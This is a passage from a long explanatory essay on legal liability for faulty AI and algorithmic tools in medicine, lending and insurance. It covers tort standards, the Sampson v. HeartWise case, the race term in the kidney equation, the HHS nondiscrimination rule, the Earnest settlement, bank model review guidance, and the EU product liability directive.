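Evidence of industry practice often comes from written standards published by organisations of engineers, companies or governments. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, studied how American courts use these standards in injury cases. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" together with "liability", then read the results and found 107 cases that discussed a standard in substance. They summarised each case and outlined their findings. They then used ChatGPT to look for further patterns and draft that part of the article, which Hurwitz revised.

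Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard was "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance alone was rarely enough to make a defendant liable. They do not say how many of the 107 cases support each point, and they warn that the sample is incomplete and unsuitable for statistics. Reported decisions also leave out most cases that settle. The main finding is still credible because it is consistent with Hand's rule on custom and with the Restatements, influential summaries of American law.

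A standard can prove different things depending on the question it is supposed to address. The table's first two columns come from cases in the sample, and the third applies each result to AI.

| Question | Decision | Equivalent for a shortcut check |
|---|---|---|
| Could the defendant have done better? | *Sappington v. Skyjack*: an expert could use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible | A 2026 standard on subgroup testing could help show that a developer could have run the tests in 2024 |
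| What did the defendant know? | *Fillingane v. Siemens*: a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 | The 2026 standard would not by itself prove that the developer knew of the danger in 2024 |
| Does the standard apply to this defendant? | *Noskowiak v. Bobst*: the court rejected workplace rules as evidence against a manufacturer because they applied to employers | A standard written for hospitals might not count against a developer |
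| Did the defendant describe its product truthfully? | *Herrera v. Sherrill*: experts could testify that a company had promoted compliance with standards without testing for it | A developer that advertised shortcut testing would need records of the tests |

There are exceptions at both extremes. A Michigan statute made federal approval of a drug a nearly complete defence for its manufacturer. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2023 that a manufacturer sued under strict liability for defective design could not present evidence that it had followed industry standards, because the jury should consider the product and not the manufacturer's conduct.

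Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards mainly as evidence, not as rules that define the duty or protect whoever follows them. Custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience of accidents, but AI standards have been written before much of that experience exists. AI engineers also lack the licensing and self-regulation that help explain why courts defer to doctors. Hurwitz and Lu predict that experts will use the standards to explain what competent development looks like, and that the parties will argue over whether a given standard fits the case. They base this forecast on older technologies such as cars and machinery, and it may take years to test because early AI lawsuits often settle before an appeal court rules.

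### What a testing policy could prove

Two published frameworks are likely to appear in such cases. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the company meets them.

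Both frameworks concern how an organisation works more than how a particular model behaves. A developer of a collapsed-lung detector could use its certificate to show that it had a process for finding risks and recording decisions, but not that anyone had tested the detector on patients without chest drains. A patient's expert could use the same framework against the developer by arguing that a competent risk assessment would have identified the drains as a risk, which researchers had already described in print. The expert would have to connect the framework's general language to testing on patients without drains, since courts sometimes exclude experts who cite a standard without applying it.

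The developer's own testing policy could be more revealing. Suppose it requires engineers to compare accuracy with and without each treatment device visible in the image, and the records show that nobody did so for this model. The policy would be evidence that the developer knew of the danger and considered the test practicable, and skipping the test would suggest that the developer had fallen short of its own standard of care. This evidence would not settle the case, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Adopting a policy also does not automatically create a legal duty to outsiders. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts usually also want proof that someone relied on the policy or that it increased the risk.

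A developer that avoided having a written policy to protect itself would remove one piece of evidence against it, but also its best evidence of care. A jury could still hear from experts that other developers ran the test and what it cost them. A developer that had run the test and recorded a reasoned decision to release the model would be much better placed, even if the decision turned out to be wrong. If the developer had skipped the test, the patient would still have to prove that running it would have prevented the injury.

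## Clinics, doctors and software makers: who must check

Medical software usually reaches a patient through a clinic and a doctor, so a developer sued over a missed diagnosis can argue that one of them should have caught the mistake. The Alabama Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in a 2023 case about heart-screening software. The software compared test results with written protocols, and no claim depended on machine learning. But the case is one of the few in which an appeal court has divided responsibility between a clinic and the maker of its software.

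### A normal report and an undetected heart condition

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited Isaac Health, a family clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and he wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic offered a battery of up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, a company in Texas. According to the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software. The software labelled each result normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

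Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe HeartWise had ever received them. The same doctor had read Sampson's electrocardiogram as normal, although a cardiologist later said the recording was too poor to interpret. At a follow-up visit in September, a nurse practitioner advised Sampson to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, and told him, by his mother's account, that he was otherwise healthy. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart-muscle disease.

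His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, HeartWise processed patient reports to help the doctors, and the clinic kept final authority over patient care. The widow's complaint had accused HeartWise of failing at interpreting scans, diagnosing heart conditions and referring patients to specialists. The court concluded that these tasks were the doctors' responsibilities.

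The widow relied on an earlier Alabama case in which a vending machine had electrocuted a child at a motel. The court had held that a company that takes on a duty by contract also owes that duty to outsiders whom a breach could foreseeably injure. In *Sampson* the court agreed that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. But it found that HeartWise was responsible for only two kinds of mistake, entering the data wrongly and failing to have "accurate protocols in its proprietary software". The complaint alleged neither, and the widow's experts gave no evidence of either. On appeal she also argued that HeartWise had designed the screening carelessly, but she had not included that in her complaint.

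The cardiologist who testified for the widow blamed the clinic. He said that the screening suited people in their fifties and that Isaac Health should never have put a 29-year-old with Sampson's history through it. The court still let the widow pursue HeartWise for fraud, because a jury could find that statements on the company's website had helped persuade her husband to take the tests. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims.

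### Would the same reasoning protect a hidden shortcut?

Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson* to show that contracts may help protect developers of medical AI. The firm is right that the licence protected HeartWise against claims about interpretation and diagnosis, but the full opinion on Justia treats the accuracy of the protocols as HeartWise's responsibility. A shortcut is much closer to an inaccurate protocol than to a doctor's misreading. If a collapsed-lung detector responds to chest drains, the fault is in the pattern the model learned. A patient could use *Sampson* against the detector's developer if her complaint alleged a faulty model and an expert could demonstrate the fault.

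The case would help the patient only modestly. Nobody had challenged HeartWise's protocols, so the court did not decide how carefully a developer must check them. The court also based HeartWise's responsibilities on its licence, and another developer could promise nothing about accuracy in its own. The patient would then have to rely on the broader principle in the vending-machine case, that a duty of care arises whenever carelessness could foreseeably cause harm.

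HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. The comparison was reasonable for a company that sorted measurements, since the clinic had the ultrasound images and could have asked a cardiologist to look at them. It is weaker for a model that interprets the image itself. A doctor can look at the X-ray and may spot the collapsed lung, but cannot tell from it that the model depends on chest drains. A doctor who receives a risk score calculated from dozens of inputs has no image to check.

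### What the profession expects of a doctor

In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement on medical malpractice that relies less on professional custom than American courts traditionally have. It defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in the circumstances. Custom remains strong evidence of competence, but a jury may sometimes find that a common practice does not meet the standard. The restatement does not bind a state's courts until they adopt it.

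*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes two cases through which English law reached a similar position. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had not given him a relaxant drug or physically restrained him. Doctors disagreed about whether to do either, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

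*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to attend and insert a breathing tube. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis and that they must have weighed the risks against the benefits. It found the opinion in that case defensible, so the health authority won. Judges seldom reject expert opinion on this ground, but Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as evidence that they will examine a decision not to use available diagnostic technology when a small risk of serious harm makes that decision illogical. Under *Bolitho*, a judge could therefore reach the same result as *Helling*, the Washington glaucoma case, but only after finding a flaw in the profession's reasoning.

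Neither test would normally require a doctor to audit a model, because hardly any competent doctors could. Both could require a doctor to know what a tool is for and read warnings about it. Suppose most doctors at a hospital stopped looking for sepsis whenever an alarm stayed silent, although published tests had found that the alarm missed most cases. Their agreement would satisfy *Bolam* only if it also had the logical basis that *Bolitho* requires, and it is hard to see a logical basis for treating silence from such an alarm as reassurance.

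### When the machine is better on average

A doctor may also face the opposite complaint, that she should have followed the model. Berz quotes a 2019 article in which Froomkin and colleagues predict that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better than doctors. Berz disagrees, arguing that a doctor who declines to defer to a statistically superior machine is not automatically negligent, because the legal test is what a person could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances.

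An average can mislead. Suppose that of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 already have a chest drain and 20 do not.

| | Found among 80 with drains | Found among 20 without drains | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| Doctor | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The model finds more cases overall, but the doctor finds twice as many as the model among untreated patients. A doctor who always deferred to the model would do worse for the people who most need a diagnosis, and she could not learn this from the totals.

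Berz proposes that a doctor has a duty to use or follow a model only if the hospital or another institution has endorsed it and the doctor has enough information to make a judgment. She divides that information into *pre-deployment transparency*, which covers what people need to know before adopting the tool, and *post-deployment interpretability*, which covers what a doctor needs to interpret a particular output. Her proposal moves part of the burden of justification from doctors to those who design, approve and endorse the tools.

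The first kind of information is easier to supply. A developer could publish the split in the table above, and a doctor could understand it in a minute. Explanations of single outputs are less dependable, as the tests of heat maps in Stanford and Hanoi showed. If courts recognised a duty to use a model only when it came with such explanations, they could also excuse doctors who ignored a tool that reliable trials had shown to save lives in every group of patients.

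Berz's point about evidence is useful whichever view a court takes. She argues that a court may draw an inference against a developer or hospital that fails to keep or disclose information within its control. A hospital that deleted the score and the model version after an injury could not then benefit from the patient's inability to reconstruct what happened.

### The race term in the kidney equation

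Hospitals have to check more than their doctors' conduct, and one widely used formula shows what such a check can involve. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a standard equation published in 2009 was

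eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The last term raised a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. The researchers included it because Black participants in their studies had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. Doctors often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak, and the term applied to every patient recorded as Black, whatever their build or ancestry.

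American patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a donor kidney when their GFR falls to 20 or below. For two 50-year-old men with a creatinine level of 3.7, one white and one Black, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 18.0 for the white man and 20.8 for the Black man. The white man could start accumulating time at once, while the Black man had to wait until his kidneys got worse.

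In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Its developers had refitted all the coefficients, and both men now get an estimate of 19.1. The new equation is fairer but less accurate for some patients. The table shows the median error against measured GFR in the developers' test data.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
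|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

A developer who looked only at these errors would have kept the race term. The task force dropped it because race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's muscle or kidneys, and because an estimate that is too high delays treatment. It also urged laboratories to make more use of cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle and gives a more accurate estimate when combined with creatinine. Race had become a *barred variable*, one that law or professional rules forbid or restrict whether or not it predicts the outcome.

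The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, then corrected the waiting list. In 2022 it prohibited the use of race-based estimates to list patients. It gave transplant hospitals a year from January 2023 to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-free equation and to apply for the waiting time those candidates had lost. By March 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had received credit for an average of about two years of waiting time.

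Hospitals could do this because the formula was public, the old creatinine results were on file, and correcting a patient's estimate took only simple arithmetic. To correct an image model's past outputs, a hospital would need the stored images and a repaired version of the model, which only the developer could supply.

### A duty to look for race, sex and age

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made a related kind of checking compulsory. Its rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals, from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, if the tool bears on clinical decisions.

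Since May 2025 hospitals have also had two continuing duties (rule text reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024). They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The rule does not prohibit these inputs. The 2021 kidney equation, for example, still uses age and sex, so a hospital has to identify it and consider the risk, but may well decide to keep using it.

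The rule was still in force in late 2026. On 1 June, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down part of the 2024 regulations but that their core protections remained in effect. The ruling concerned gender identity (Federal Register, 2026) and did not affect section 92.210.

The duty to identify tools would cover the old kidney equation but not many shortcuts. A chest X-ray network has no input labelled "sex", but it can detect a patient's sex from the image. A hospital that checked only its tools' lists of inputs would miss that network, even though the general ban on discrimination still applied to its use. The rule is even less likely to cover models that rely on chest drains or antibiotic orders, because these do not measure any of the listed traits. A patient harmed by such a model would normally have to sue for negligence or a defective product.

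HHS has said that in judging a hospital's efforts it may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A small rural clinic would therefore be expected to do less than a university hospital. How much either can do depends heavily on what the developer discloses.

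### The end of compulsory disclosure

From January 2025, companies that sold federally certified medical-record software had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with it. In a letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they include the tool's intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and any use of demographic information. Vendors also had to apply risk management to these tools.

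Both duties end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies the software, removed them in a rule it completed in October. ONC had proposed to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria and abolished only 14, but it still removed the model card requirement. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports this removal. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not from removing the model card requirement alone.

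ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the work they required discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the proposal. Some pointed out that the cards mainly served the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. This is the stronger argument, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the nondiscrimination rule would be the only federal minimum they had to meet. No federal rule would then specifically require anyone to check such a tool for a shortcut unrelated to race, sex, age or the other listed traits.

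The loss is limited because none of the 31 items required a vendor to alter a suspected cue and measure the effect. A vendor could describe its training data and validation truthfully and still sell a model with a shortcut. But the cards did help hospitals start looking for shortcuts. A description of training data could reveal that sick and healthy patients came from different places, and a list of validation sites could reveal that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere.

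Repeal does not lower the standard of care in negligence. Vendors produced the disclosures for nearly two years, so they would struggle to argue that producing them was impracticable. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises it to ask again at every update. The hospital would do better to ask for test results too, such as accuracy among patients without drains, and for the right to run and publish its own tests. A large hospital group can probably get these terms, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

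### What each party can find out

| Party | What it can examine | Checks within its reach | What it will usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, inputs and the model itself | Tracing the source of each class of data; removing or altering a cue; retraining | How patients, equipment and habits differ at each customer |
| Hospital | Its own patients' scores, treatment and outcomes, and whatever the vendor discloses | Testing accuracy locally, by group and before treatment; recording when staff overrule the model | Which feature inside a closed model caused a bad result |
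| Doctor | One patient and the output for that patient | Comparing the output with an examination; noticing that the patient does not suit the tool | Patterns that appear only across many patients |

The developer should run any check that needs to happen only once, because separate tests at 500 hospitals would mostly find the same fault. It should also give its customers the results, even where no regulation requires it.

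A hospital should check what is particular to its own patients. American courts already expect hospitals to review doctors' competence before letting them practise, and a patient could argue that hospitals should take similar care in choosing software. A hospital can compare past scores with outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did for the sepsis alarm, and can record when its staff disagree with the model. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in Texas in which AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and clinicians' review raised the figure to 84%. A hospital can't learn from such a record why the model was wrong, but it can see that something needs investigating and has a reason to press the developer for an answer.

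Doctors should have the narrowest duty. They can check whether a patient resembles the people the tool was built for, which might have kept Joshua Sampson out of a screening programme for people in their fifties. They can also take worrying symptoms seriously even when the tool's result is normal. A developer that uses a licence clause about clinical judgment to leave the search for shortcuts to doctors is giving the task to the people least able to do it.

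## Lenders, banks and insurers: existing duties to justify a variable

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to start testing its lending models every year. The state's Attorney General had investigated Earnest under a consumer protection law that bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Earnest denies the allegations in the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Because the case settled without a trial, no court has tested the state's account.

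### A school's default rate in a borrower's score

Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. Staff chose the variables and weights that they expected to predict default, and applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted.

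The Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that does not mention race still falls more heavily on one racial group. The settlement does not give the size of the gap.

The state also objected to how Earnest had built and checked its models. It alleged that Earnest:

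- never tested its models for disparate impact;
- chose variables without firm procedures for deciding whether they predicted default or ability to repay;
- designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce decisions made with the earlier one;
- had a policy that someone must certify each new lending criterion to the compliance officer, who never received a certificate.

A lending model trained to copy past decisions learns the habits of earlier staff, and its agreement with them does not show that it can predict who will repay. Singh blamed a similar mistake for the problems with the first sepsis alarm, which learned to predict when clinicians would act.

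Federal law also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's staff picked the reasons from a menu that sometimes left out variables such as the school's default rate. When the real reason was missing, they chose another. The software that generated reasons sometimes failed, and an employee had to guess why the model had declined the application. This duty forces a lender to find out what its model relied on in each refusal, which no rule described so far requires of a hospital. But a lender can meet the duty by reporting the reason accurately, even if it was a bad reason to refuse the loan.

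Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for discrimination each year, and again after events such as a model update. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters and test results, and store every applicant's inputs and the model's prediction. An expert could use those records to reconstruct a disputed decision. Earnest must also adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and it may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank as an input.

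### Unsound, or sound but barred

The allegations combine two complaints that need different evidence. One is that a variable is unsound, meaning that nobody has good grounds to expect it to predict the outcome in the intended use. The other is that a variable is barred even though it may predict well, as with race in the kidney equation.

A lender can investigate both complaints by training its model with and without the variable. Suppose that removing the school's default rate leaves the model's AUC at 0.74 and shrinks the gap between white and Black applicants' approval rates from 12 percentage points to 7. The variable widens the gap without improving prediction, so the lender has no reason to keep it. Suppose instead that removing it shrinks the gap by the same amount but lowers the AUC from 0.78 to 0.74. The variable is then useful, and the lender has to ask whether the law allows it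 and whether another variable, such as the applicant's own income, would predict as well with a smaller gap.

The accuracy half of this experiment has the same weakness as the pneumonia project. A lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, just as the hospitals had outcomes only for patients they admitted. If a lender refuses most applicants from certain colleges, its records contain little evidence of whether those applicants would have repaid.

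The settlement bans Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate but leaves open whether the variable was unsound there. A college that prepares its students badly could plausibly leave them with low earnings and debts they cannot pay. But a refinancing lender can look at the applicant's own earnings and repayment history, which should already reflect much of that.

The discrimination complaint depends on law that can change. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. But Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection statute as well as federal credit law, and a national lender has to satisfy the law of the strictest state in which it lends.

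### What a bank's model reviewer examines

Earnest is a lending company, not a bank. Since 2011, federal regulators would have expected a bank with a similar scorecard to have someone other than its developers review it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes how to do this review. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

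The guidance divided a model's validation into three parts. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as customers and markets change, and outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what happened. *Conceptual soundness* concerns the reasons behind the design, and a reviewer assesses it by examining:

- **The written case for the model.** Developers document the theory behind it, with support from published research and sound industry practice, and justify any proxy, a variable that stands in for something they cannot measure directly.
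- **The alternatives.** Developers and reviewers compare the chosen approach with other theories and methods.
- **The data.** The records should resemble the customers on whom the bank will use the model.
- **The response to changed inputs.** Reviewers alter inputs, singly and together, and check that the output moves as expected.

Switching one input from "no asthma" to "asthma" would have exposed the rule in the pneumonia model, and the developers would have had to justify it in writing.

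Much of a model's design depends on judgement, and under the guidance, reviewers checked that this judgement was well informed, systematic and documented. If Earnest chose variables as the state alleged, it would have failed this check even if every variable had turned out to predict default.

Reviewers were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, would not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing themselves if an independent person critically examined their work. The Federal Reserve and OCC called the whole process "effective challenge" and held that it required incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers therefore needed explicit authority to dispute the developers' choices. If the review found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model until it had fixed them, except under very tight constraints.

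Conceptual soundness required a written reason to expect a variable to predict default, though not proof that the variable causes it. Someone with no stake in the model's approval had to be able to challenge that reason. Of the duties in finance, this requirement is the closest to a check for causally illegitimate features.

### The guidance in force in late 2026

Regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness and effective challenge but makes both more flexible. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. Examiners can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law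 or operate unsafely.

The new text also lets reviewers use interpretability measures or compare the model with others when examining its theoretical construction is impractical. This suits machine learning models, which seldom start from a theory, but both substitutes can miss a shortcut. Explanation methods often miss cues that the user does not already suspect, and comparing models does not reveal a fault they share.

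The revised guidance covers machine-learning models. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple fixed rules, so it would not have covered the rule that Earnest, by the state's account, used until June 2023 to automatically reject every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

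The OCC partly filled the gap for generative systems on 4 November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). Following a recent executive order, the framework calls "Super Intelligence" what the OCC previously called artificial intelligence. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, regardless of the technology's sophistication. Its components include independent challenge, testing and documentation. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no new supervisory expectations for banks.

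State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for these inspections. A bank that uses a language model in lending can therefore expect questions about it, but no federal guidance document requires the bank to justify the cues the model relies on. The bank must still give rejected applicants accurate reasons, whatever technology it uses.

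### What an actuary has to show

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) covers how actuaries, who estimate insurers' costs and help set their prices, sort customers into risk groups. Under the standard, an actuary should choose characteristics that relate to the expected outcome, and can demonstrate the relationship by showing that experience, such as the cost of claims, correlates with the characteristic. The standard states that "it is not necessary for the actuary to establish a cause and effect relationship".

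The main argument for this rule is adverse selection, in which customers who know their own risk choose policies in ways that cost the insurer money. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers who each cost it $400 a year and 1,000 who each cost $800. It breaks even by charging everyone $600. If a competitor finds a characteristic that separates the two groups and attracts half of the cheaper drivers, the first insurer's average cost rises to about $667. It has to raise its price, and more of the cheaper drivers leave. This can happen whether or not the characteristic causes accidents. The standard's example is the nineteenth-century societies that failed after selling life insurance at rates that ignored age.

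Causation is also hard to prove, since nobody can randomly assign people an age or a credit record. An insurer setting a price is forecasting costs, much as the hospital manager forecasts next winter's deaths. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from a trade body for mutual insurers, argues that courts judge a rating factor by its predictive accuracy and have refused to require a causal connection. The R Street Institute, a think tank, adds that requiring intuitive explanations could exclude good predictors, because a statistically sound variable may be counter-intuitive.

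One objection to using a correlation without a known mechanism is that it may disappear without warning. Another is that it may be due to chance. An insurer that screens 1,000 irrelevant variables with a test that wrongly passes 5% of them will find about 50 that seem to predict claims. Repeating the test on fresh data would still pass two or three of those, and asking why they would predict claims may catch them. A variable that predicts claims can also stand in for race or another trait that insurers may not use. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* describes consumer advocates' demands for more protection against such proxies.

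The Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision of *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* would take a middle course. It would require a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary, but still not proof of causation. It also tells actuaries to consider unintended bias and to understand how the law treats effects on protected groups. Comments closed in May 2024, but in late August 2026 the revision was not among the adopted drafts listed in the Board's *Past Exposure Drafts*, and the 2005 rule was still current.

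### Credit history in car insurance

Suppose an insurer finds that drivers with poor credit histories cost it more in claims. Only the actuarial standard is written for this situation, but the other two approaches can be applied by analogy.

| Approach | Question about credit history | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial standard | Do claims vary with it? | Claims records that show the correlation, and a check that the law allows its use |
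| Bank model review under SR 11-7 | Why should it predict claims, and will it continue to? | A documented theory, comparison with alternatives, tests with changed inputs, and monitoring |
| Discrimination testing, as in the Earnest settlement | Does it put one racial group at a disadvantage? | Prices for each group, with and without the variable |

The bank reviewer's question is worth asking even when the correlation is strong. Credit history may correlate with insurance claims because people who are careful with money also drive carefully, or because people short of cash claim for small dents that wealthier drivers would pay to repair themselves. If the second explanation is right, an insurer can legitimately use credit history to set a driver's premium, since it is a fair guide to what she will cost them. An employer choosing delivery drivers could not, because it is a poor guide to how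 safely someone drives.

Neither explanation would help an insurer in California or Massachusetts, because those states bar insurers from using credit history to price car insurance, however predictive it is. Removing credit history from a model's inputs may not be enough, because the model could partly reconstruct it from other information, such as whether the customer pays in instalments.

If a developer of medical models copied only the testing in the Earnest settlement, it would miss most shortcuts, because cues such as chest drains are an unsound basis for a prediction but are not prohibited.

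### Whether model review works and who could enforce it

There is little public evidence on how often bank model review catches faults. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that reviewers could show their influence with a record of models the bank had changed after validation, but they gave no figures for such changes. The Federal Reserve cites 15 years of supervisory experience in the 2026 revision but gives no figures either, and banks rarely publish their validation reports.

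Model review failed in its best-known case. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a badly flawed new model of trading risk that contained spreadsheet errors. The portfolio it measured lost about $6 billion that year. One case cannot show how well review works in general, so the argument for it rests mostly on logic: a reviewer who has no stake in the release and must see written reasons is more likely than the team that wants to ship the model to ask why asthma lowers a risk score.

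AI developers have no licensing body, but that matters less here than it might seem, because bank model reviewers need no personal licence either. Actuaries do have a professional standard-setter, yet their rule requires less explanation than SR 11-7 did. Banks instead have an outside examiner who can ask for the file. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for checking banks' AI systems, but their authority over banks does not extend to every company that develops AI.

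Customers could supply some of the pressure on developers to document their models. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank that buys a model should understand its conceptual soundness, design and development data, even though the vendor may keep parts of the model secret. A developer that wants to sell a credit model to large banks therefore has a commercial reason to document these things, and could give a hospital the same kind of file. A small clinic would have less power to insist on one.

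Courts could supply the rest after an injury. An expert might cite SR 11-7 to show that companies had been able to organise independent review of a model's reasons since 2011. The developer could answer that regulators have since withdrawn the guidance, but this is weak because the replacement retains independent challenge. A stronger answer is that the guidance was written for banks, since in *Noskowiak v. Bobst* a court refused to apply rules for employers to a manufacturer.

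A frontier model has no list of variables, but a reviewer could pick one advertised use and ask the developer to write down which cues should affect the answer, which should not, and what happened when someone changed them.

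## The European Union's product liability rules for software

A bank examiner can ask a lender to justify a variable in its model, but an injured patient has usually had no way to compel an explanation from a developer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, requires member states to let courts order developers to disclose evidence from 9 December 2026. Member states must pass national laws to implement the directive, which allows few departures from its text.

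Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. Software counts as a product. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union adds that this includes software customers use over the internet, and that AI developers count as manufacturers.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither set of rules applied to a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. A model already on the market stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

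People can claim for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Discrimination or financial loss alone does not count, so a borrower wrongly denied a loan because of a model's output would need another legal basis. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This matters in pathology, where many tools are built on another developer's foundation model.

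### What makes a model defective

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect and considers all the circumstances, including how the developer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and which safety rules apply.

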